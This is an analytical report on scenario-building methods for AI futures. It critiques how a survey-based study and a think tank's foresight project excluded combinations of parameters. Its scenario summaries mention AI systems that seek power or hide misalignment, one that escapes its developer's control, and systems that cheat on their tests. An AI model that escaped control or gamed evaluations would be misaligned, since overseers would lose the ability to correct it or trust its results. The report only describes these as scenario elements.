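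The experiment is only indirect evidence about a CCA, because the participants were graduates recruited online, not domain experts, and they estimated single quantities instead of judging pairs. But it gives a facilitator reason to worry that judges told to reject implausible pairs will also reject improbable ones. Asking judges how a pair could come about, and what would surprise them about it, might keep more of the unusual futures in.

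Many AI scenarios raise a further difficulty, which explains the "2" (for "squared") in Nordmann's title. It may be reasonable to say that police in a world with mind-reading would arrest people before they commit crimes, even though such a world is implausible. Similarly, whether superintelligence will arrive is a separate question from what regulators would do if it did, and only the second question concerns the combination of superintelligence and regulation.

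Nordmann doubts that foresight methods can settle claims of this kind. He would either reduce them to claims about trends already under way or treat the imagined world as a thought experiment rather than a prediction. A group that needs to plan for superintelligence cannot always reduce its claims to current trends, but it can at least state its assumptions, as Nordmann also asks.

### Three pairs from Kilian and colleagues' list

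Kilian and colleagues define all their values in an appendix, so readers can test pairs against the exact wording. They did not sort pairs by the grounds for rejecting them, and the verdicts here are again mine.

The definitions of low capability and a fast takeoff contradict each other. Under low capability, AI systems "remain approximately as capable and general as current systems". A fast takeoff begins with a roughly human-level system that improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. If systems stay near the level of 2022, when the paper came out, no human-level system exists to start the process. The pair should therefore get an X whatever one believes about AI, which removes a sixteenth of all combinations, or 944,784. The two values are compatible only if they apply to different dates, with capability staying low for decades before a takeoff. The group can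 rule out that reading by stating that all values describe the same period.

**A lone individual under the current paradigm.** The appendix describes the individual as a private developer who discovers an advanced AI capability. Under the current paradigm, existing machine-learning methods scale up to advanced general systems. These definitions do not conflict, but there is a fairly strong empirical obstacle, because scaling up takes a great deal of computing power, which few individuals can afford. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a UK government discussion paper based on the state of AI in 2023, expected that in the short term the few companies with the necessary resources would build the frontier models.

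The objection to pairing an individual with the current paradigm may not hold in every combination. Another of Kilian and colleagues' parameters covers what accelerates progress, and one of its three values is a "compute overhang", in which a new algorithm or overlooked insight uses existing hardware far more efficiently. One person with such an algorithm might be able to develop an advanced system on rented machines. An X against the pair would remove 1,259,712 combinations, a third of which include the overhang. It is also unclear what the individual has to do. The other actors on the list develop the first advanced system, but the individual only "discovers" a capability, which could mean finding an unnoticed ability in a model that a company has already trained. A K would fit this pair better than an X. If the group wanted to go further, it could reject the pair only where no overhang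 occurs.

**Strong international governance during an arms race.** In the arms race, countries compete for global dominance and governments turn leading AI companies into an arm of military power. Strong governance means safety agreements, verification and an international body. Kilian and colleagues give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its nuclear inspections as an example. Racing and arms control can clearly coexist, as they did during the nuclear arms race. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. A judge should therefore not give this pair an X merely because many people would expect rivals to refuse such controls.

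The precedent still does not show that the pair is likely for AI. Kilian and colleagues' definition includes verification measures for states unwilling to sign, whereas Cold War inspections depended largely on consent. Missile silos may also be easier to count than AI systems. Nordmann is cautious about precedents in general. He gives the example of a convicted offender who has had fifteen years of treatment in prison. People can reasonably disagree about whether the old offence still makes a new one plausible. The nuclear precedent refutes the claim that rivals never accept controls, but the group would need evidence about AI to conclude that the pair is likely. The survey does not provide that evidence, because respondents rated an arms race and strong governance separately. Rejecting the pair would remove 1,259,712 combinations, more than the logical contradiction removes.

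### How wording decides the verdict

A small change in a definition can change the ground on which a pair is ruled out. In the example with 81 combinations, rejecting a short timeline with a slow takeoff was debatable. Kilian and colleagues use almost the same labels, but they define a slow transition as one in which powerful capabilities develop over "decades or longer". Their shortest timeline has high-level machine intelligence arriving before 2040, less than two decades after they wrote. Under those definitions, the pair is close to a contradiction.

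A definition can also contain an assumption that its label doesn't suggest. Kilian and colleagues have a parameter for the dominant class of risk, whose values are misuse, failures and structural risks. The definition of misuse begins by stating that alignment is under control, which the word "misuse" doesn't imply. Read strictly, this definition contradicts all three values of a separate parameter for technical safety: goal alignment remains unsolved, AI systems seek power, or hidden misalignment persists inside them.

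A group that applied this reading would rule out every future in which misuse is the main danger, even though respondents gave misuse a likelihood of 62 out of 100. Those futures make up a third of the list, or 5,038,848 combinations. Ritchey's software would require the group to add another technical-safety value. Dropping the alignment clause from the definition of misuse would be simpler, and it would also let the group consider the easily imagined case of criminals using AI while alignment is still unsolved.

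Vague or overlapping definitions can also lead two judges to disagree about a pair even when they picture the same events, because they assign those events to different parameter values. For example, the appendix places the under-20-year timeline before 2040 and the 20-to-40-year timeline between 2035 and 2070, so a system that arrives in 2037 belongs to both.

Narrowing a definition can protect an exclusion from evidence. Suppose a group doubts that strong governance is compatible with an arms race and, after hearing about the Cold War, redefines an arms race as a contest in which states accept no limits. The two are now contradictory, and the Cold War is no longer a counterexample because it doesn't fit the new definition. But a future in which states race under partial controls is still just as possible. The group has to represent that future with another value, or the model will omit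 it without anyone having argued against it.

### Keeping preferences apart from facts

Ritchey considers normative constraints as important as logical and empirical ones, but he wants groups to keep them apart so that nobody passes off ideology as evidence or hides a legitimate ethical concern behind a spurious factual argument. In his 2022 overview, he says groups must use normative constraints carefully and label them clearly. He also asks participants to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or just odd.

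A normative exclusion does less harm when the people making it control the outcome. The Swedish fire chiefs were designing their own service, so they could rule out having equipment without training and then make sure it did not happen. An AI company that removed an arms race from its scenarios would not prevent one, and would lose the chance to prepare for it. A government that helps decide whether the race continues has partial control, so it might reasonably set aside some values of that parameter when designing its own policy. It would still need those values when considering what other governments might do.

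Ritchey's software lets a group attach its own labels to a pair instead of an X. A label can mark a pair as possible but unrealistically expensive, too risky for staff under normal circumstances, or a "wild card" that depends on an emerging technology. Another marks pairs that need a decision from senior managers, who do not attend the sessions because they tend to dominate the discussion. In a model of AI policy, officials could use that label for a pair such as strict domestic limits on AI development while a rival state races ahead. Even if they think the pair unwise, the officials should keep it in the model and leave the decision to ministers, who could choose it.

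## Did the survey-based study of fifteen million AI futures prune by dependency?

Kilian and colleagues probably did not rule out combinations through dependencies between parameters. Katzke read them as doing so, and their description of the method supports him, since it includes a cross-consistency assessment (CCA), which checks whether pairs of values are compatible. But their respondents never judged whether two values fit together, and the number of pairs the researchers kept suggests that they rejected few or none for substantive reasons. They produced four scenarios by scoring each pair separately for likelihood and impact, then using an algorithm to group pairs with similar scores.

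### What respondents rated

Kyle Kilian began the project as a graduate student. In April 2022 he posted *AI Alternative Futures* on LessWrong to find respondents, and he also approached universities, AI companies and existential-risk organisations. He and his two co-authors, all at the US government's National Intelligence University, put the paper online that November, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, probably because people found impact harder to judge. Respondents answered anonymously and described their own expertise. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

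The worksheet for *AI Alternative Futures* has 46 rows, one for each value. In each row the respondent picks the value's likelihood, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and its impact on society, safety and security. The researchers told respondents to rate each value independently. This is a reasonable way to stop one answer from influencing the next, but it also means the survey collected no opinions about which values go together.

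Respondents did not all use the same scale. On the worksheet, "highly likely" meant 91 to 100 per cent. In *Scenario Mapping*, another online version of the survey, "very likely" meant 80 to 95 per cent, and respondents were asked to think more about plausibility than probability. For several questions, they were also asked to assume that transformative AI would happen or already had. Anyone who did so could hardly rate low capability as likely, since it means that AI systems stay about as capable as those of 2022. In the comments under *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian conceded that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

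The averaged ratings can't be read as probabilities because they add up to more than 100 per cent. Respondents gave high-level AI a likelihood of 42 per cent within 20 years, 66 per cent in 20 to 40 years, and 43 per cent in more than 40 years, which makes 151 per cent. The first two bands overlap slightly, but not enough to explain the excess. The ratings for the four takeoff speeds add up to 188 per cent. The order of the ratings still shows that in 2022 this group thought high-level AI was most likely to arrive between about 2042 and 2062. By mid-2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AGI in 2050, on a demanding definition and assuming it comes before 2100, while forecasters on Metaculus expected a first general AI system in 2032.

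### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues worked in five steps. First, they averaged the ratings for each value and listed the values along both sides of a matrix, so that each cell represented a pair. Second, in the CCA, they removed inconsistent pairs and gave each remaining pair the average of its two values' scores. Third, they calculated correlations and drew the values as a network. Fourth, they grouped the pairs with the k-means algorithm. Fifth, they wrote up the groups as scenarios.

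K-means sorts points into a preset number of groups. It places that many centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Here each point was a pair of values, positioned according to the pair's likelihood and impact scores. The researchers asked for four groups, then assigned each value to the group in which it scored highest.

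| Scenario | Takeoff and arrival of advanced AI | Who develops it, and how they compete | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | slow, after about 2062 | an individual or small group, while countries turn inward | misuse, mainly cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | moderate and competitive, 2042 to 2062 | several large companies with near-monopolies | institutions cannot keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | unexpected, from many interacting systems, 2042 to 2062 | several large companies with near-monopolies | misaligned goals in runaway networks |
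| Emergence | fast, before 2042 | one company or state programme in Asia, during an arms race | AI systems that seek power or hide their misalignment |

The researchers considered Accelerating Change one of the more plausible futures. Emergence came out as somewhat unlikely but with a very high impact.

### Counting the pairs

Kilian and colleagues started with 15,116,544 combinations of fourteen values and had 1,120 pairs after "controlling for redundancy and inconsistent relationships". The difference between these numbers doesn't show how much they pruned, because a pair is not a whole combination. The two are easy to confuse because the researchers call both "scenario pairs". In a smaller example of theirs, four parameters with four values each give 96 pairs and 256 combinations before any are removed.

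The researchers do not report how many pairs they started with, which is needed to work out how many they removed, but it can be calculated from their list of values. Their stated total of 47 values appears to be a miscount, since the table of results and the worksheet both have 46. These 46 values form 981 pairs across different parameters, fewer than the 1,120 the researchers say they kept. Even counting pairs of values from the same parameter, 46 values form only 1,035 pairs, and 47 would form 1,081.

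Three additional values probably explain the excess. The paper's appendix ends with three superintelligence scenarios that do not belong to any of the fourteen parameters. In one, the internet becomes intelligent; in another, independent AI agents spread through networks of sensors; and in the third, many narrow systems merge. Three superintelligence values also appear in the network results, so the researchers seem to have included them in the analysis. If they are treated as a fifteenth parameter, they add 3 × 46 = 138 pairs and bring the total to 1,119.

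That is one short of 1,120. The close match suggests that the researchers removed pairs within the same parameter, such as "fast takeoff" with "slow takeoff", and almost nothing else. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a value paired with itself. If they rejected no pair from two different parameters, all 15,116,544 combinations remain under the rules of GMA.

The 1,120 cells could also include each pair twice, because the matrix has every value on both axes. They would then represent only 560 different pairs, and the researchers would have removed 421 of the 981, or half of the 1,119. But "controlling for redundancy" most naturally means dropping the second appearance, and rejecting hundreds of pairs would have required hundreds of judgements that the researchers do not describe.

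In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian wrote that he planned to rank the consistency of each pair, for example a fast takeoff with moderately wide distribution, and hoped to interview experts after the survey. He also told a commenter that a project like this was hard to do in six months.

### Why an average cannot reveal a conflict

The study rejected no pairs, and its likelihood scores did not capture dependencies either. A pair's score is the average of the ratings its two values received separately, so a conflict between the values does not lower it. In the example that Kilian and colleagues give, respondents rated AGI at 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive takeoff at 0.55, so the pair scores 0.53.

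Suppose for a moment that the two ratings are probabilities, and picture 100 equally likely futures. AGI occurs in 51 of them and a competitive takeoff in 55. The two cannot occur together in more than 51 futures, because AGI occurs in no more than that. They also have to overlap in at least 6, because 51 and 55 add up to 106 and there are only 100 futures. The probability of both therefore lies somewhere between 0.06 and 0.51. For any two events A and B, the limits are

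max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If AGI and a competitive takeoff were independent, the probability of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. If they are related, it could be anywhere between the limits, and we cannot work out where from two separate ratings. But 0.53 is above the upper limit, so it cannot be the probability of both. The limits also assume that the two ratings refer to the same set of futures. If respondents rated AGI on the assumption that transformative AI arrives, their rating would be lower without that assumption, and so would the upper limit.

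The same problem affects every pair. A pair of values can't be more probable than the less likely of the two, but the average of their ratings is never below that limit, and equals it only when the ratings are identical. The average therefore can't detect values that conflict, because it gives every pair at least the probability it would have if the less likely value always occurred with the other.

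Averaging has the same fault even if, as Kilian could fairly answer, he asked about plausibility and was not trying to predict anything. Every future with both AGI and a competitive takeoff also has AGI, so the combination should not be more plausible than AGI alone.

The published ratings for takeoff, timeline and the spread of AI show that the score depends little on whether two values are compatible. One pair in the table combines a slow takeoff with arrival in under 20 years, which is nearly contradictory under the study's definitions. The other two pairs have no such problem. The scores are averages of the published ratings.

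| Pair | Likelihood score | Impact score | Compatible by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow takeoff, arrival in under 20 years | 0.375 | 0.490 | hardly |
| slow takeoff, arrival in over 40 years | 0.380 | 0.270 | yes |
| slow takeoff, AI confined to one lab | 0.355 | 0.475 | yes |

The near-contradiction has almost the same likelihood score as the natural pairing of a slow takeoff with a late arrival. It is also so close to the third pair on both scores that k-means would very probably group the two together.

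Averaging also lets high ratings make up for a low one. If thirteen values in a combination are each rated 0.6 and the fourteenth is rated 0 because it is impossible, the combination still averages about 0.56. In a CCA, a single X is enough to remove a combination.

Anyone could calculate all 981 likelihood scores in the matrix from 46 averages, one for each value, so the matrix adds no information about the pairs beyond the separate ratings. The table from Ritchey's rescue-service group had only 144 cells, but each recorded a judgement about that pair of values, or about the two parameters they belonged to.

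### Correlated ratings are not dependent events

Kilian and colleagues looked for dependencies in their third step by calculating correlations. They found, for example, a strong negative correlation between a fast takeoff and arrival in more than 40 years, and concluded that such values could influence each other. If the correlations compare respondents, as seems most likely, people who thought a fast takeoff likely tended to think a late arrival unlikely. The correlation would then be between opinions, and the events themselves may not be related in the same way.

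If half the respondents to a survey are cautious and give events A and B a 30 per cent chance each, while the other half give each event 70 per cent, the ratings for A and B will be perfectly correlated. This is true even if every respondent thinks the two events are unrelated.

A planner could still learn a little from that correlation. If she trusted both halves equally, she would start by giving B a 50 per cent chance. If A then happened, she would have some reason to think that the second half was right. The first half gives A and B together a 9 per cent chance and the second half gives them 49 per cent, which averages to 29 per cent. Dividing this by the 50 per cent chance of A gives B a new chance of 58 per cent. So even a perfect correlation between the ratings moves her estimate by only eight points, because she now gives more weight to the second half.

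Respondents can also believe in a dependency that produces no correlation between their answers. Suppose they all agreed on the likelihood of a fast takeoff and on the likelihood of an early arrival. Their answers wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlation, even if they were all convinced that an early arrival would make a fast takeoff much more likely.

The negative correlation between a fast takeoff and a late arrival is poor grounds for ruling out that pair, because people who expect AI soon may also expect it to develop fast. A late arrival could even make a fast takeoff more likely, since forty more years of chip-making would leave a lot of hardware for a new algorithm to use.

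The researchers also correlated whole parameters, after averaging the ratings of each parameter's values. Some of these correlations are very high, such as 0.993 between the timeline and the type of developer. But a correlation between two whole parameters cannot show which timeline goes with which developer, which is what we need to know to exclude a combination. The meaning of the likelihood averages is also unclear. If every respondent's likelihoods for three timelines added up to 100 per cent, everyone's average would be a third, and there would be no variation to correlate. Since the ratings add up to much more than that, some of the correlation may only reflect that some respondents rate everything highly.

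The researchers drew the correlated values as a network and found two communities. One leans towards fast takeoffs and centralised control, the other towards slower or more widely shared development. These are recognisable schools of thought about AI, but two values in the same community cannot always occur together. The second community, for example, contains both moderate and strong international governance, and both a new paradigm and a hybrid one, even though a combination can contain only one value of each parameter.

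The researchers did not exclude values because of negative correlations either. In the Accelerating Change scenario, they kept several values that were negatively correlated with its main features. For instance, governance and safety standards improve despite the geopolitical rivalry. The researchers considered such values useful because they made unusual combinations possible, and the nuclear arms race suggests that this one could happen. But keeping them is the opposite of what Katzke described. A method that pruned by these relationships would have had to remove those values or explain why they were exempt.

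### Grouping in place of exclusion

The four scenarios nevertheless seem mostly coherent. Balancing Act combines a slow takeoff with a late arrival, and Emergence combines a fast takeoff with an early one. The impact ratings account for much of this coherence. Balancing Act has the lowest-impact values for takeoff speed, timeline and degree of spread, Emergence has the highest-impact values, and Accelerating Change has middling ones.

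| Parameter | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | slow, 0.20 | competitive, 0.50 | fast, 0.88 |
| Timeline | over 40 years, 0.34 | 20 to 40 years, 0.59 | under 20 years, 0.78 |
| Spread of AI | decentralised, 0.40 | multipolar, 0.56 | centralised, 0.75 |

Each scenario therefore represents a level of severity. This fits Kilian's stated aim for the survey, a continuum of risk from good to bad, and values that respondents considered equally dangerous often do belong together. But the method excludes futures that are mild in one respect and severe in another, even if nobody has judged them implausible. In one such future, AI makes little progress until the 2060s and then becomes superintelligent within days. In another, advanced AI arrives before 2040 and countries cooperate to manage it.

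None of the four scenarios includes international cooperation. Countries isolate themselves in Balancing Act, companies build monopolies in the next two, and states race in Emergence. The survey covered cooperation, and the researchers never called it inconsistent with anything, but they describe the four scenarios as options that "span the universe of plausible futures". A diplomat who took that at face value might conclude that the study had considered a cooperative future and found it implausible.

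The researchers also chose the number of scenarios. They explain that k-means can produce a few broad groups, say two to four, for detailed stories, or up to ten tighter ones. Researchers who exclude implausible combinations instead cannot set the number in advance.

Grouping works best on whole combinations, after the contradictory ones have been excluded. The researchers could have removed every combination that contained a contradictory pair, then grouped the rest by how many values they had in common and picked one from each group. Unlike grouping pairs by their average scores, this would have ensured that every scenario passed a consistency check and given combinations of mild and severe values a chance of being picked.

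### How much the forecasts matter

In his review for Convergence Analysis, Katzke warned against trusting the four scenarios more than the expert forecasts behind them. But the scenarios come from separate ratings, so they depend on the respondents' opinions even more directly than he thought. There are no agreed relationships between parameters to compensate for errors about particular values.

The impact ratings need at least as much scrutiny as the forecasts. Balancing Act and Emergence would be hard to tell apart by likelihood alone, because respondents gave fairly low ratings to most of the values for both in the table above. The impact ratings separate the two, but they come from only 42 surveys and from the question that respondents found harder to answer.

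The reader who challenged Katzke on LessWrong argued that scenarios can predict better than the forecasts behind them if experts agree on how one thing leads to another. The reader gave two examples. The first was that AGI within five to ten years is plausible if current trends in computing power continue and AI needs no new paradigm. The second was that if today's language models cannot be scaled up to AGI, AGI could arrive at almost any time between 2040 and 2100. An expert can accept both statements without knowing which condition holds. The reader compared building a scenario to forming a coherent hypothesis.

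The study contains something like these two statements. Its network places the current paradigm in the same community as arrival in under 20 years, and a new paradigm in the same community as arrival in over 40. Emergence and Balancing Act contain the same pairings. The respondents may well have had the reader's reasoning in mind. But the first community also links early arrival with weak governance and with development in Asia, and it is less obvious why early arrival should lead to either of these or follow from them. The survey had no "if" questions, so its results can't show which links the respondents would defend as cause and effect and which merely reflect a general outlook.

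The reader's argument is therefore sound for scenarios that experts build from shared beliefs about cause and effect, but it gives little support to these four. To test it, researchers would have to ask people with opposing views the same conditional questions. FRI, the institute behind the tournament that Katzke discussed, brought together a suitable group in April and May 2023 for a project on why people disagree about AI risk. Eleven participants were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. If two such groups gave similar answers while still disagreeing about what will happen, scenario builders could use those answers as dependencies without first settling whose forecast is right.

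## Which AI futures did policy foresight teams discard, and have events borne them out?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank whose five scenarios came up earlier, ruled out combinations by judging which values belong together, and it published four of these exclusions with reasons. Kilian and colleagues apparently did not do this. Two of the exclusions remove futures that the CFG team considered less relevant rather than implausible. A third, probably by accident, removes every future in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year and there is no treaty. For the fourth, the team assumed that the US and China would not start an AI arms race until AI had greatly accelerated AI research. Events in 2025 came close to contradicting that assumption.

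### Nine parameters out of 25

The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment should go, and kept the nine in the table. Each has only two values, yes and no. "R&D" stands for research and development. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

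| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can make the whole AI R&D process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | a known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the work |
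| Narrow US lead over China | the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | the public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US-China rivalry | both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
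| Multilateral safety agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, while all 25 would have given 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. Dropping 16 parameters therefore cut the number of combinations by a factor of 65,536. The four exclusions cut it further by a factor of less than three. The choice of parameters limited which futures the team could consider much more than the exclusions did, yet the Centre for Future Generations explains only 13 of the 16 omissions.

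The team wanted parameters that were as causally independent as possible, so it dropped "downstream" parameters, because other parameters largely determine them. Job losses, for example, depend heavily on how autonomous AI systems become. It also dropped "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly through their effects on other parameters. These included a public backlash, a global recession and a sudden takeoff to superintelligence. Kilian and colleagues' study, however, uses takeoff speed as one of its main parameters.

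Looking for independent parameters first leaves fewer combinations to exclude later, because a parameter that depends entirely on the others adds combinations but no new futures. Suppose the team had kept job losses as a parameter, and that mass unemployment occurred whenever AI automated AI research and never otherwise. The list would have doubled to 1,024 combinations, and exclusions would then have cut it back to 512. Exclusions can deal with any dependencies among the parameters that are kept.

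Several links remain, as the Centre's reasons for choosing the nine show. Powerful open-weight models make large-scale misuse more likely and make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead. A clear front-runner can spend more time on alignment. Large-scale misuse could affect the chances of an arms race or a treaty. Most of these links only make a combination more or less likely, so they cannot justify ruling it out.

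Dropping an upstream parameter can also hide a link between two of the remaining parameters, because it may influence both. The team dropped a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In its explanation, the team wrote that such a crisis could slow the growth of computing power and make a US-China arms race more likely. Once Taiwan is off the list, a group can easily overlook this reason why slow AI progress and intense rivalry might occur together, and the team later excluded almost exactly that combination.

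### Four exclusions and 210 survivors

The team looked for pairs and triplets of values that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, instead of reading all 512 combinations. It published these four rules, though it may have used others. The rule names and the labels for their grounds are this report's own, and the last two columns assume that each rule is a strict exclusion.

| Rule | What it excludes | Main ground | Combinations it removes | Of these, removed by no other rule |
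|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | no automated AI R&D, alignment unsolved | irrelevance to the decision | 128 | 42 |
| Front-runner | a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | supposed contradiction | 64 | 30 |
| Open-weight | powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | irrelevance and a manageable number | 128 | 70 |
| Rivalry | escalating US-China rivalry, no automated AI R&D | causal expectation | 128 | 42 |

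The number of survivors is easiest to find by grouping the parameters that appear in the same rules:

- No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both values remain.
- Open-weight models and guardrails form four pairs, of which one rule removes one, leaving three.
- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement form eight triplets, of which one rule removes one, leaving seven.
- Automated AI R&D, alignment and rivalry also form eight triplets. If AI R&D is automated, all four pairings of alignment and rivalry remain. If it is not, the only one left is solved alignment without rivalry. That leaves five.

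No rule connects one group with another, so 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210 of the original 512 combinations remain. The Centre does not say how many its team had left.

The open-weight rule removes 70 combinations that all the other rules would keep, the most of any rule, although the team says explicitly that it did not find them unlikely. A reader who treats the 210 remaining combinations as the only plausible futures would therefore wrongly dismiss at least these 70.

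### From combinations to stories

The team then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. It started from situations it considered essential to cover, such as US-China tension turning into conflict, and asked whether changing another parameter would alter the lessons for policymakers. If not, it merged the variation into an existing scenario. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that this step removed some nuanced variations. It also decided not to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

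Twenty experts from research institutes, civil society and government commented on drafts, and the team revised the stories substantially in response. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense stand-off was equally worth considering, so the final scenario has an ending for each. The team also added an ending to another scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

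The result appeared in July 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present five scenarios with two endings each:

- **The Plateau:** AI progress stalls, and smaller, cheaper models spread.
- **Big AI:** a few American companies come to dominate the economy.
- **Diplomacy:** an AI system escapes its developer's control, and the shock leads countries to cooperate.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China launch secret state-backed projects.
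- **Take-off:** AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent.

CFG introduces its five scenarios using only two variables, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. The scenarios contain much more detail, but nobody can trace them back to particular combinations among the 512. In the one worked example of a group, the team left the parameter values blank.

### Two rules about relevance

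The team argues that if AI agents can't greatly speed up AI research, AI systems are less likely to become highly capable, so it matters less whether anyone has solved alignment. That is a sensible reason to give alignment lower priority in futures without automated AI R&D. But the alignment rule oddly excludes the futures of this kind in which alignment remains unsolved and keeps those in which researchers have solved it. The futures it keeps are probably less likely than those it excludes, because researchers would have found a way to align superhuman systems without having any to test it on.

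The Plateau breaks the rule because AI agents do not transform AI research in that scenario, and nobody finds a reliable method of alignment. Developers struggle with systems that cheat on their tests instead of learning the task. Özcan and colleagues were right to include this future, which many sceptics of rapid AI progress would consider the most likely of the five. They could have avoided the conflict by merging the two alignment values whenever AI R&D is not automated. The list would still have 210 entries, but 42 of them would each cover two futures, one with alignment solved and one without.

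Even the claim that alignment matters less in these futures is doubtful. The team uses a separate parameter for economically useful agents, which can be "yes" while automated AI R&D is "no". An agent that can run a company's accounts but cannot triple the pace of AI research could still do serious damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

The open-weight rule has a different problem, which is that its notation contradicts its explanation. The Centre for Future Generations explains that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse are more useful for policy. But the notation excludes the pair powerful open-weight models = 1 and guardrails against misuse = 0. A zero means that the guardrails are not sufficient, so the rule removes the misuse the team wanted to study. To match the explanation, the excluded pair should have guardrails =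 1. Correcting the mistake replaces 70 of the 210 surviving combinations but leaves the total unchanged, so checking only the total would not reveal it.

Changing the zero to a one may not be enough, since the parameter refers to guardrails in closed models and biological design tools. In one ending of The Plateau, outsiders strip the protections from an open-weight model, and criminals use it to attack retailers and local governments. Closed models could still have sufficient guardrails in that future. Read strictly, the corrected rule would then remove it for combining powerful open-weight models with sufficient guardrails, even though the team wanted to keep futures like it. A parameter for whether large-scale misuse occurs, whatever the type of model, would fit the team's purpose better.

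### The missing Chinese front-runner

The front-runner rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China, unless there is a multilateral agreement. The team assumed the two could not both be true while private companies lead AI development. That is correct if the front-runner is American, because a company a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of its top Chinese competitor, so the US lead is not narrow.

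The rule is not correct if the front-runner is Chinese. The table counts the US lead as narrow whenever the top American developer is less than a year ahead, even if it is behind. If a Chinese developer led the world by a year, there would be a clear front-runner and, by this definition, a narrow US lead. Without a treaty, the rule excludes that future, as well as one in which a European company is a year ahead while American and Chinese developers are level. A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead contradict each other only on the unstated assumption that any front-runner would be American.

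The Centre's explanation of the rule describes the narrow lead as the US being *at least* a year ahead, which is the opposite of the table's definition. The two values are also compatible under this definition, because an American company a year ahead of everyone satisfies both. Under it, the rule would remove futures with an American front-runner and no treaty.

None of the five published scenarios has a Chinese developer a year ahead. In Arms Race, China catches up in 2027 by stealing American models but then falls behind again. The team may have had good reasons to doubt a Chinese lead, but it gave none, because the parameter's name obscured that possibility. The parameter could have had three values: the US at least a year ahead, the two countries within a year of each other, and China at least a year ahead. The team would then have had to keep the Chinese lead or argue against it.

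A Chinese lead of a year in AI has not become less likely. GO-Science, the UK Government Office for Science, wrote in June 2026 that the US no longer had uncontested leadership in AI. It also warned that China could pull ahead after 2030 in a scenario where AI progress slows. This is still far from a year's lead, but a European or British official would want to think about such a lead before it happened.

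### Did the rivalry come first?

The team excluded scenarios in which US-China rivalry escalated without automated AI R&D because it thought governments would be unlikely to make AI a national-security priority unless AI was producing exponential gains in research. It had drafted scenarios by September 2024, so it probably settled on this rule before then, and the two years that followed are a reasonable test of it. The rule fails if both governments launched large projects to win an AI race before AI agents could triple the pace of AI R&D.

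The agents were almost certainly not that good in 2025. The team tracked research automation with RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in a limited test in early 2025. Benchmark scores do not translate directly into speed, but in June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, estimated that AI had made the company's engineering about 10 per cent faster, well below the threshold of 200 per cent.

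It is harder to tell whether anyone crossed the threshold in 2026. GO-Science, citing METR, reports that by February the best systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours around 50 per cent of the time. Companies also report how much of their code or research AI handles, but a company could hand over most of its coding without tripling its overall pace, because people still have to check the results and experiments still have to wait for chips. In the Take-off scenario, agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because computing power is limited.

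If a company crossed the threshold in 2026, a rivalry that escalated afterwards would be consistent with the rule, so the clearest test is whether the rivalry had already escalated in 2025. The Centre gives three examples of a big state project, any one of which is presumably enough: an investment of over $10 billion, the nationalisation of companies, or a far-reaching partnership between government and industry.

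There is a fairly good case that both countries met this standard. China set up the third phase of its state chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), partly in response to American export controls. In January 2025, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. His administration titled its July AI strategy "Winning the Race". In November, he launched the Genesis Mission, which brings government laboratories and companies together to use AI in science. In his order, he compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project.

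The case against is that the Centre's definition also requires both governments to be trying to outpace each other in a race for a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Stargate's money was private, and the Genesis Mission was mainly for scientific research. China's chip fund supports an industry that also supplies cars and phones, and the national AI fund China set up in early 2025 had about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), which is below the threshold. Özcan and colleagues would probably not have counted spending alone, since in Big AI they have China invest heavily in AI and chips but "stop short" of a full-blown arms race. In mid-2026, GO-Science described an arms race only in the most extreme of its scenarios for 2030.

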